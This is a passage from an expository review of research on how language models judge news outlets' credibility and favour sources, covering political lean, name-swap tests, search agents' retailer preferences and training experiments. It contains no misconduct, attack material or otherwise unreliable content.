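If each model had made its own random mistakes, averaging the nine would have removed most of them. For n raters who correlate r with each other and v with the experts, the average of their standardised scores correlates with the experts at

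v × √n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

With v at 0.50 and r at 0.79, the formula gives 1.5 ÷ √7.32, or about 0.55, so averaging nine models would barely improve on using one. If the models had nothing in common except what they shared with the experts, r would be 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25, and the formula would give 0.87. It is exact only for Pearson correlations, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.87 is large enough that this hardly matters.

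The models must therefore share much that the expert scores don't contain. Some of it could be real information that the experts missed, and some is shared error, as with aldf.com. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models were trained on the same descriptions of news outlets, in which case Goldman's argument about followers applies to the models. Yang and Menczer also point out that somebody could exploit this by publishing fake reviews of news sites for developers to collect as training text.

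### Do the models favour one side?

To test for political bias, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 of the sites that an earlier study had scored by the politics of the people who shared them. That study matched more than half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations. A site shared only by Democrats scored −1, and one shared only by Republicans scored +1. Yang and Menczer called sites below zero left-leaning and sites above zero right-leaning, so the labels describe who shares a site, not what it publishes.

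Comparing the models' average ratings for the two groups would have been misleading, because the left-leaning sites also had higher expert scores. Yang and Menczer therefore subtracted the expert score from the model's rating for each site:

bias score = model's rating − expert score

In an invented example, experts rate the Lantern, an outlet shared mostly by Democrats, at 0.80 and the Anchor, shared mostly by Republicans, at 0.60. If a model rates them at 0.85 and 0.55, their bias scores are +0.05 and −0.05, and the model's ratings favour the Lantern by 0.10 more than the experts' do.

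Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites in this way when the prompt included nothing about politics. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant lean. Yang and Menczer summarise the size of each lean with a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two groups' average bias scores divided by its standard error. With this many sites, even a tiny lean can be significant, so the test is better evidence of the lean's direction than of its size. For example, if the bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the sites were evenly split, a lean of just 0.015 on the 0–1 scale would count as significant.

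The researchers then added a sentence telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites as Republicans, and all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites as Democrats. As Independents, five showed no significant lean and four still leaned left, but less than they did as Democrats. The Independent ratings also agreed with the experts better than ratings from models with no assigned role, and averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about as well.

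One sentence was enough to reverse the lean, so a single number can't fully describe a model's stated rating of an outlet. The models had learned how people on each side talk about the news, and the prompt affected which side they imitated. This worries Yang and Menczer because an assistant that adapts to its user's politics might adapt its ratings too.

### Two problems with subtracting the expert score

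The bias score measures a model's lean relative to the experts, so any slant in their scores distorts it. Suppose the Lantern deserves 0.70, but the experts gave it 0.80 because they share its politics. A model that rates it 0.85 is too generous by 0.15, but its bias score is only +0.05. A model that copied the experts exactly would show no bias. The audit therefore understates how far the models lean left if conservatives are right that expert ratings favour the left, and overstates it if the experts are too hard on left-leaning sites.

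Subtraction also assumes that the model and the experts use the scale in the same way. A model with no political preference might still avoid high and low ratings. This table shows what happens to the two invented outlets in that case.

| Model's habit | Lantern (experts: 0.80) | Anchor (experts: 0.60) | Bias scores | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the left | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.10 to the left |
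| Halves every score's distance from 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.15 and −0.05 | 0.10 to the right |
| Stretches every score's distance from 0.5 by half | 0.95 | 0.65 | +0.15 and +0.05 | 0.10 to the left |

Squeezing the scores towards the middle lowers them most for outlets with high expert scores, which in this dataset are more often left-leaning. This makes a neutral model look biased to the right, and would hide part of any real bias to the left. Stretching the scores has the opposite effect.

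Squeezing is the more likely of the two. When a model's ratings correlate with the experts' at only 0.50, its average rating rises more slowly than the expert score unless its ratings are at least twice as spread out as the experts'. Seven models leaned left even though the test was probably tilted the other way, which makes the finding stronger.

The audit can't show where the lean comes from. One possible source is the amount of text from each side in the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) identified 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets and counted their pages in several open training collections. In one of them, RefinedWeb, the left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of documents and the right-leaning ones 0.22%. The left-leaning outlets therefore supplied about six times as many documents in total, but only about 1.6 times as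 many per outlet. These counts don't show whether more text from an outlet makes a model rate it higher.

### The words that models cite

Yang and Menczer gave their models only each site's address. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each site was reliable or unreliable. NewsGuard rates slightly more than half of these sites reliable. The models matched NewsGuard's rating on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but matched it less often on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick classified 35% of the reliable sites as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%.

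Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This comparison needs no subtraction, but it could exaggerate a lean to the left. "Reliable" covers a wide range of scores, and if the right-leaning sites in that group tend to be closer to the cutoff, a neutral model would reject more of them. Squeezed scores would instead hide a lean to the left. Since the two studies found the same lean with methods that probably err in opposite directions, these models most likely did favour left-leaning outlets relative to the experts.

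Loru and colleagues also asked each model for keywords that justified its verdict and for words on the page that had determined it. The models justified their verdicts with keywords about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting for reliable sites, and about misinformation, conspiracy and bias for unreliable ones. Among the words from the pages, "local news" tended to go with a verdict of reliable, and "trump", "biden", "deep state" and "fake news" with a verdict of unreliable. When the models only summarised what a site covered, the keywords for the two groups overlapped much more. Reliable and unreliable sites seem to cover similar subjects, and Loru and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how a site presents those subjects.

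This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt listed the rating before the keywords, so the models probably produced the keywords to justify a rating they had already given. A better test would be to edit the homepages, for example by removing the word "Trump" from a page to see whether its rating changes.

Seeing a site's homepage improved the models' ratings only modestly. When Loru and colleagues gave the models just the address, Gemini's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the information these models needed to rate the sites was already in their weights.

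The researchers compared models with people on a set of 31 Italian-language news sites. They recruited 50 Italian speakers, mostly young adults, who each judged six of the sites, and they used a group of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The people and the agents followed the same steps: each picked five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each chosen criterion and gave a verdict.

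The agents and people both put factual accuracy first. The agents usually ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The agents' preference is closer to professional practice, although NewsGuard gives disclosure of ownership and financing only 7.5 points out of 100.

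The agents called every unreliable site unreliable, but they also rejected many reliable ones, including about 80% of the sites that people had accepted. Catching every unreliable site is not very impressive, because an agent that rejected almost everything would do the same. People matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance, but they had only 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session, which left little time to check anything.

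Loru and colleagues conclude that people reason about content while models rely on statistical associations. This conclusion goes beyond the results, because the experiment recorded which criteria people and models chose and what verdicts they reached, but not how they reasoned.

### Experts, Democrats and Republicans

Expert ratings are only one standard, and the public often disagrees with them. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three openly available models with both experts and voters. The models were Llama 3.3, Mixtral (from the French company Mistral) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The study covered 27 American and 20 German outlets that had a Media Bias/Fact Check rating and survey results broken down by political camp. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the credibility of the American outlets.

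| Ratings from | Media Bias/Fact Check | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed with the experts far more than with any group of voters, and more with Democrats than with Republicans. The experts showed the same pattern, since the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as more factual tended to be the ones Republicans trust less. Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that models may look left-leaning because they follow the experts rather than because of any political stance of their own. This could explain part of the lean in other studies, but Yang and Menczer had already subtracted the expert scores and still found a lean.

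Some of the numbers in the table don't fit together. If two sets of ratings each correlate strongly with a third, they can't be unrelated to each other. The lowest possible correlation between Mixtral and Independents, given how each correlates with the experts, is

0.84 × 0.77 − √((1 − 0.84²) × (1 − 0.77²)) ≈ 0.30

and the study reports 0.08. The same problem affects the other two models. A likely explanation is that the researchers put a different question to the models for each comparison. They asked about factual reporting on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale and about trustworthiness on the scale of the polling company YouGov. The models may have ordered the outlets quite differently for the two questions, or the analysis may contain an error.

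If the question did make the difference, the size of the effect is surprising, because the models' answers were otherwise fairly stable. When the researchers repeated a prompt ten times, Mixtral gave its most common answer 98% of the time and GPT-OSS 87%. Whether the prompt asked a model to "rate" an outlet or give its "opinion" made little difference, and switching between German and English had small, inconsistent effects.

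The study also marks Llama's correlation of −0.24 with Republicans as statistically significant. With 27 outlets, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than one time in five, so the result is poor evidence that Llama distrusts the outlets Republicans trust.

In Germany the models' correlations with the experts were higher still, between 0.86 and 0.93. The survey there divided people into seven groups, partly by their attitude to mainstream media. People who agreed with mainstream media had views of the outlets' reliability close to the experts' (0.86), while the views of those who rejected it had almost no correlation with the experts' (−0.08). Despite this disagreement about reliability, the models, the experts and all seven groups put the outlets in almost the same order from left to right politically.

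The correlations of 0.80 and above are much higher than the 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's audit. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because the margin of error for a correlation of 0.8 with 27 outlets runs from about 0.6 to 0.9. The outlets had to be prominent enough for a national survey, although popularity made no clear difference in the earlier audit. Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS were newer than the models in that audit, but Mixtral was older and did just as well on the American outlets. Neves and colleagues also used a single expert rater, Media Bias/Fact Check, instead of a combined score.

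Some of the agreement may come from models repeating published ratings they memorized, rather than evaluating the outlets. GPT-OSS named one of the rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations, including Media Bias/Fact Check 88 times, and Llama did so in a handful of cases. The training data for both models evidently included text about the ratings. A model could also repeat a memorized rating without naming the source.

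### Outlets that few people describe

Memorised ratings should help models less in countries where few ratings exist. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) applied Yang and Menczer's method to the country's 20 most popular outlets, again with nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The results look similar to Yang and Menczer's. The models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 on average and with the human ratings at 0.45.

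With only 20 outlets, the correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence of a resemblance, since the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.75. The human ratings are also unreliable. They came from 32 people with a background in journalism or media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29, and six of the outlets were unknown to more than half of them. One of those six, Dainik Amader Shomoy, still received a perfect 1.0 because the average left out everyone who had not heard of it.

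Prama and Islam report that most of the models rated outlets aligned with the Awami League about 1.5 times as credible as outlets aligned with its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. But the human respondents considered 19 of the 20 outlets independent, so the party labels came from the models. These labels also varied between models. Five models linked the newspaper Prothom Alo to the Awami League and four labelled it independent. Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled every outlet independent. Because each model supplied both the labels and the ratings, the difference in ratings could come from how it assigned the labels. The study is better evidence that the models have little information about these outlets than that they are biased towards a political party in Bangladesh.

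Local newspapers in rich countries have the same problem. *MEDIAREF* (2026) tested models' background descriptions of news outlets and found that most of the descriptions of 34 local outlets were uninformative and hard to verify. One model described The Jackson Sun as trying to be balanced "like many local newspapers", which would fit almost any local paper.

### Newer models

Later studies suggest that stated ratings have not improved much, though none repeats the 7,523-site audit. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, to rate 132 news sites. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores that Yang and Menczer used. That figure pools old and new models, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 did alone.

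The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.5, which *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* used for comparison in July 2026. GPT-5.5 sorted 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge. Its answers matched Media Bias/Fact Check 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Half of the sites had appeared only after the release of Llama 3.3 in late 2024, so a model could have learned little about them.

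A system built on Llama 3.3 got 55 of the 60 right without knowing the sites' names. It read their articles, checked the claims through Google and looked for propaganda, bias and misleading headlines. It then turned the results into a rating using a small set of decision rules, which the researchers had fitted to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other sites. The system had therefore learned that rater's standards, while GPT-5.5 had not. In a separate test on 300 sites, GPT-5.5 read up to five articles from each and matched only 58.9% of the ratings, so reading alone probably doesn't explain the system's advantage.

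Results can look much better when a study uses only famous outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* put eight mastheads, from the New York Times to the National Enquirer, on identical articles and measured how strongly a small model that reads images favoured "yes" when asked if the source was credible. Its ranking correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.88, but with only eight outlets the margin of error ran from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also rated the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, whereas the experts ranked them the other way round. Across seven such models, the larger ones came closer to the experts, but in Yang and Menczer's audit larger models were not consistently better. Four respected outlets and four tabloids are easy to rank, and a model could do it well even if it had learned nothing about the thousands of smaller sites that a search might return.

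## Changing the outlet's name on the same item

People ask language models for news, products or research papers more often than they ask them to rate a news site, and the model picks from whatever a search returns. Audits of stated ratings can't show whether a source's name affects that choice, so researchers also measure behavioural preferences.

### One story under two names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and ten open models with 1 to 15 billion weights. They had ChatGPT write pairs of short articles on the same event, such as a concert that ended early because of rain. They then put an outlet's name on each article, told the model to act as a news editor, and asked which article it would publish "based on journalistic standards". They used 60 outlets, split equally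 among left, right and centre, and paired each outlet with every other equally often.

An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If a model ignored the names, every outlet would score about 50%. If it always followed one fixed ranking, the 60 percentages would be evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the standard deviation was 18 points. It rose to 29 when the researchers left out the articles and asked directly which of two outlets had higher standards, so the model's stated preferences were much closer to a fixed ranking than its choices between articles were. Across models and types of source, the stated ranking matched the ranking implied by the model's choices closely in some cases and poorly in others, so asking a model about outlets is an unreliable way to predict what it will choose.

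A model's preferences also depended on the subject. In one version, the models chose which of two research papers belonged on a university reading list. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. In product comparisons, the electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A single number per source can't describe such preferences. A sensible reader would also trust a medical journal more on medicine, but the models didn't always favor the more relevant source. For papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a well-known workshop on machine translation.

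Other results look less like judgement, because the models' preferences seem to depend partly on wording. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. When the researchers replaced names with an outlet's age, models often treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of years. An impostor with a similar name might therefore inherit some of an outlet's trust, a risk that Khan and colleagues raise but did not test.

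### Left, right and centre on 3,855 events

Real articles differ in quality as well as in source, so Khan and colleagues collected coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that sets articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. The model read all three articles about an event and chose one to publish, again based on journalistic standards. The researchers tested six conditions, three of which were swaps.

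| Condition | What the model sees | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | Titles and text | Which articles the model prefers without the names |
| Source shown | Titles, text and the true outlets | How much the names change that preference |
| Told not to be biased | The same, with an instruction to disregard preconceptions about outlets | Whether the model can ignore the names on request |
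| Labels swapped (three versions) | The same articles, with the names of two political groups exchanged | Whether the choice follows the text or the name |

The swaps are the most informative. Suppose that, with the true names, a model picks the left-leaning outlet's article for 50% of events and the right-leaning outlet's for 15%. The researchers then swap the names. The model will still pick the right-leaning outlet's article for 15% of events if it relies entirely on the text, but for 50% if it relies entirely on the name.

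Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when the names were shown. When the names were swapped, these models shifted towards right-leaning articles that carried a left-leaning or centrist name. Smaller models from the same developers chose more evenly. Khan and colleagues conclude that the names strengthened a skew against right-leaning articles and that source preferences were a dominant factor in the choices. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) had already drawn a similar conclusion in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, based on the citations in AI-generated search answers.

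If a model in a test of political bias picks fewer articles from conservative outlets when the outlets' names are shown, it may be responding to the arguments or to the names, and only swapping the names on the same articles can separate the two. A response to the names need not be political either. In the researchers' list of 60 outlets, the left-leaning group includes the Associated Press, and the right-leaning group includes Breitbart and *The Epoch Times*. A model that chose outlets only by their reputation for accuracy could still favour the left-leaning group.

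Models were told not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to judge whether each article was well rounded and supported its claims. This instruction made little difference, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. The result shows only that this particular wording failed. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outlets' names affect how models judge an article's political slant and summarise it, and that an automatic search for better prompts reduced the effect.

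### Do word counts explain the rankings?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the rankings arose simply because models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards". The models' training data is not public, so the researchers counted how many documents in ten widely used text collections contained both the phrase and an outlet's name.

How often an outlet appeared with the phrase doesn't alone explain the preferences. Fox News appeared with it in many documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it in fewer and ranked high.

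The test does not rule out the reputation hypothesis, because it did not account for the documents' content. An article accusing Fox News of abandoning journalistic standards counted the same as one praising the BBC for upholding them. If models condense descriptions of outlets, as Yang and Menczer suggest, an outlet that people often criticise would have a high count and a low rank. Sorting the documents into praise and criticism would make the test fairer. A stronger test would remove them from a small model's training text and check whether its ranking changed.

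### Is it a mistake to use the name?

Someone judging an article's journalistic standards from a few paragraphs can't see whether the reporter called both sides or an editor checked the quotations, but the outlet's record is evidence about both. If two articles look equally good, then by Bayes' rule the one from the outlet with the better record is more likely to meet those standards. In the experiment with matched articles, the name was almost the only relevant difference, and a model that used it was arguably answering the question. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

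The percentages also don't show how much weight the name carried. The researchers turned off random sampling and made the model choose one article. If it rated the Associated Press's version even slightly more likely to meet the standard, it would choose that version every time. A win rate near 100% can therefore come from a strong preference or from a weak one that nothing else in the prompt offsets.

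The swaps show that anyone who can falsely put an outlet's name on an article can exploit a model's trust in that outlet. They don't show that the trust was misplaced, since a human editor who trusts Reuters would also think better of an article that falsely carried its name.

The influence of an outlet's name is easier to call an error when the model was told to judge only the article, since a user may have good reasons for wanting that. A media teacher might ask for a blind comparison, or a reader might want the fullest account of an opposition party's argument, regardless of which outlet published it. A model would also be wrong to overlook visible flaws in the text because the outlet has a good reputation, or to rank the outlets incorrectly. Khan and colleagues did not compare the models' rankings with the outlets' records, so their results can't show how often the models were misled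 by the names.

### Agents that search for products, hotels and papers

An agent, a model that takes actions such as searching, rarely finds the same item under two outlets' names. Its results differ in content, and the sources it seems to prefer may simply have the better results. Song, Park and colleagues designed a comparison for this situation in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026). They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. The newest were low-cost models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each agent searched the live web, saw up to ten results with a title, an extract and an address, and selected any it judged suitable.

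A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Its input was only each result's title and extract, with source names removed. Song and colleagues then paired results in the same list that came from different sources but met exactly the same requirements. For example, a rug on Walmart's site and one on eBay's might both be round and beige, with no price shown for either.

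Agents may favour results near the top, so the researchers showed each list repeatedly, moving every result along one place each time, until each had appeared in every position. They compared the Walmart rug with the eBay rug at each position, such as when each was in third place. Walmart wins a comparison if the agent selects its rug and not eBay's. If the agent selects both or neither, the comparison is a tie.

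A source that mostly faces unpopular rivals will win often, so a plain win rate would mislead. Song and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which works somewhat like chess ratings and takes account of the opponents. It gives each source a rating β, where the average source has a rating of 0. Against that average source, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions e^β, 1 and ν × e^(β/2), where ν sets how common ties are. The preference score is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss:

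preference score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

With β at 0.4 and ν at 2, the source wins 30% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties the rest, for a score of 10 percentage points. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for some common sources across the 12 models.

| Source | Type of search | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
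| eBay | Products | −18 | +23 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology (an archive of language research) | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium (a blogging site) | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The models mostly agreed with one another, although they disagreed about Amazon and eBay. The researchers then looked at pairs of items that were equal except that one met a requirement the other did not. They counted only the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it avoided, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time. This fell to 2% when the sources were swapped, and was 19% when the model had no clear preference between them. These figures are medians across combinations of model and type of search. For the 68%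 figure, the individual results ranged from 48% to 97%.

Avoided sources affected most models' choices more than preferred sources did. These models passed over the better item more often when it came from an avoided source and the other item came from a neutral one than when it came from a neutral source and the other item came from a preferred one.

Some of this is probably good judgement that the matching didn't account for. Being a paper wasn't one of the requirements for papers, so a Medium post about a method could match the paper that introduced it, and an agent that chose the paper would look biased against Medium. A Facebook post about a hotel may also be harder to book from than a booking site. Social media and video sites are among the sources that models avoid most, so cases like these could account for much of the 68%. They can't easily explain why ten of the 12 models prefer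 Booking.com while half avoid Expedia, since both are hotel booking sites.

Song and colleagues also used the same runs to classify the sources and to count how often the worse item won. If a source's pages have fuller extracts, its items may win for that reason, and this would appear as a source preference in both results. The researchers therefore changed the source information directly.

The researchers first hid addresses and source names in the saved search results. In the 11 models tested, restoring them raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change. The researchers then paired items from preferred and avoided sources, swapped the addresses but kept the text, and this time required the agent to choose exactly one item. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the item with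 the preferred address 63% of the time for products, 60% for hotels and 57% for papers. Llama 4 Maverick did so 82% of the time for products. All 36 differences were in the same direction, though three were not statistically significant.

The name therefore matters by itself, but it can also carry real information. Some agents used it to guess a missing price. One, asked for a shirt under $50, chose Walmart's because of "typical Walmart pricing". When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both items, all five models chose the preferred source less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. They still chose it 59% to 94% of the time, so guesses about price explain only part of the preference.

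Instructions worked unevenly here too. Telling agents that the address had no relation to the price changed their choices by about one point at most. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap lowered the preferred retailer's share by between 7 and 23 points. Giving agents a competing assumption had more effect than asking them to drop the old one, but the developer has to know which retailer the model avoids, and the new assumption may be false.

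### Training that rewards the better product

Song and colleagues also asked how such a preference could arise in post-training. If items from one shop usually meet the user's requirements better, a model rewarded for choosing better items could learn to favor that shop, even if the reward never depends on the shop's name.

To test this, they trained three models with 8 or 9 billion weights using direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method. The model sees a prompt with one chosen answer and one rejected answer. Let Δ be the log probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let Δ₀ be the same difference before training. Training reduces

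loss = −log σ(0.1 × (Δ − Δ₀))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer more than it did at the start. Nothing in the formula refers to a source, but any part of the prompt that helps predict the chosen answer can affect what the model learns.

Each of the 5,000 training pairs contained two real products found for the same shopping request. One product met exactly one more requirement than the other, and it was always the correct answer. The researchers replaced the real shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto's name was on the better product in 50% of pairs in one version of the training, 80% in another, and 20% in a third. The products and the correct answers were the same in all three versions. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a product's position did not indicate whether it was the correct answer.

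The test used new requests and pairs of products that met the same requirements. Every product appeared under both names and in both positions, so a model with no preference would choose Kelto half the time. The researchers repeated this with two other pairs of invented names, then with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table gives the range of results as the percentage of choices that went to the first source.

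| Sources | Before training | On the better product in 50% of pairs | In 80% | In 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | about 50 | about 50 | 70–75 | 25–29 |
| Amazon against a rival | 54–63 | 50–52 | 78–83 | 18–25 |

The models learned to prefer names that had previously meant nothing to them. Within the training data, this was reasonable. If a model can't tell which of two products is better, and Kelto's is better four times out of five, Kelto is the best guess. The preference becomes a mistake when the model applies it to products that are equally good. Random tags had a similar effect when researchers trained a model on documents, though that model learned which statements to absorb rather than which product to select.

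All three models began with a mild preference for Amazon, and training with balanced pairs almost removed it. This suggests that a developer could check preference data for sources that appear unusually often in the winning answers, then balance them. Balancing every source would be unwise, though, because some deserve their advantage. Balancing Reuters against a site that invents stories, for example, would teach the model to ignore a useful difference.

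The experiment shows that post-training can create a source preference, but not that it created the preferences in the 12 search agents. Song and colleagues did find that, among the sources that appeared most often, those whose results met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations from 0.60 for hotels to 0.78 for products. The same pattern may have been in the models' training data, but they could have learned it from ordinary web text in pretraining, and the requirements may have missed other differences in quality. The experiment also focused on a single task and tested the models on prompts in the same format as the training. Ordinary post-training covers many tasks, and a shop's name may be much less strongly linked to the right answer.

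Other evidence suggests that post-training affects how strong a preference becomes. Khan and colleagues tested two models built from the same Llama base model. When the models chose between matched news articles, the standard deviation of the preference percentages was 19 points for Meta's own assistant and 4 points for a version that DeepSeek had trained on its reasoning model's output. Together with Yao and colleagues' evidence from base models, this suggests that pretraining and post-training both contribute to these preferences.

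### Outlet credibility inside models that read images

*Brand-as-Memory*, the July 2026 study that put eight mastheads on screenshots of identical articles, recorded the choices of a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and also traced the name's effect through its layers, the successive steps in which it processes its input. The log odds that the model would call the source credible averaged +6.3 under the *New York Times* masthead (odds of about 560 to 1 in favour) and −4.6 under the *National Enquirer*'s (about 100 to 1 against).

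They then varied the evidence in the articles. The well-sourced version named its sources and cited public records, while the poorly sourced version used anonymous sources and sensational language to report the same facts.

| Outlet | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Four respected outlets | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Four tabloids | −1.0 | −4.2 |

Changing the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much effect on the answer as changing the quality of the sourcing. The answer stayed "yes" for respected outlets even when the sourcing was poor, and good sourcing was not enough, on average, to get a "yes" for tabloids. The study interprets this as deference to the outlet over the evidence, but the question was whether the page was a credible news source, and a respected newspaper can still be one after publishing a weak article.

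The table also resembles what Bayes' rule would produce from two independent pieces of evidence. Better sourcing added about 3.3 to the log odds for the respected outlets and 3.2 for the tabloids, so the model still used the sourcing when the item carried a tabloid's name. Whether it gave the outlet too much weight depends on how informative the name and the sourcing are, which the study did not measure.

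When the researchers told the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the gap between respected outlets and tabloids on poorly sourced articles fell by 89%, from 5.8 to 0.65. This seems to conflict with the failed instruction in Khan and colleagues' test. The models and tasks differed, but the difference in results may also come from how the effect was measured. If a model had to choose between two otherwise equal articles, the remaining gap of 0.65 could still lead it to pick the respected outlet every time, and the instruction would appear to have had no effect.

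To find where the outlet's name affects the answer, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two screenshots that differed only in the masthead, the *Daily Mail* or the *National Enquirer*. They copied the internal activity at one layer from the *Daily Mail* run into the *Enquirer* run and measured how far the answer moved:

transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) ÷ (*Daily Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

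A transfer of 0 means copying the layer changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the *Daily Mail*'s score. In the 28-layer model, transfer stayed near 0 up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. A model from another family showed a similar rise at about the same relative depth.

The researchers describe these layers as where the model forms its credibility judgement. That may claim too much, because they copied activity only at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Earlier layers could have recognised the outlet at the positions that hold the image and passed the result along. The experiment shows where information about the outlet reaches the answer, but the model may store the outlet's reputation elsewhere.

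They also found a pattern of activity at layer 20 associated with low credibility. Adding it when the model read a respected outlet's page cut the gap on poorly sourced articles by 41%, so this activity influences the answer. Adding it also lowered the scores of respected outlets that the researchers had not used to find the pattern, but the effect was only about 61% as strong.

The researchers used only eight famous outlets. They gave the four respected ones a broadsheet layout and the four tabloids a tabloid layout. When they tested layout alone, it had a much smaller effect than the name, but layout and name still varied together in the main comparison. The outlets they added later, such as NPR and InfoWars, also have strong reputations, good or bad.

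## Governments, experts and the appearance of rigour

Models are trained on a lot of text about Reuters and Walmart, but many of the sources they are given have no established reputation. A search may return a town registry's record or a post by a stranger with a doctorate. People have the same difficulty when choosing between experts in a field they know little about.

### What a layperson can go on

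In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the question directly. He describes five kinds of evidence that could justify trusting one expert more than the other.

| Evidence | Why it can help | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | An expert who answers every objection, while the rival answers none, probably knows more | A polished speaker can seem better informed than a clumsy one |
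| Agreement from other experts | Independent experts are unlikely to make the same mistake | Followers repeat their leader's mistakes |
| Ratings and credentials from other experts | Someone qualified has examined the expert's competence | They also rest on agreement between experts |
| Interests and biases | An expert with no reason to mislead is a safer guide | A whole field can share a bias |
| Track record | Luck rarely explains repeated success | A layperson often can't find it out |

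Experts' interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The number of experts on each side matters less than it seems to, because a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

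Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Someone who can't answer a question about astronomy can't at first mark an astronomer's answer either, but Goldman points out that hard questions can become easy with time. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, though anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something laypeople don't.

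Unlike a layperson, a language model can often check an argument itself. When it can, it has less need for indirect signs such as credentials.

### Registries, newspapers and strangers

Schuster and colleagues have a model choose between two tables that disagree on one detail. Their experiment removes nearly all the evidence Goldman describes. The sources are invented, so they have no track record, and they offer no arguments. The model can see only what type of source each one is.

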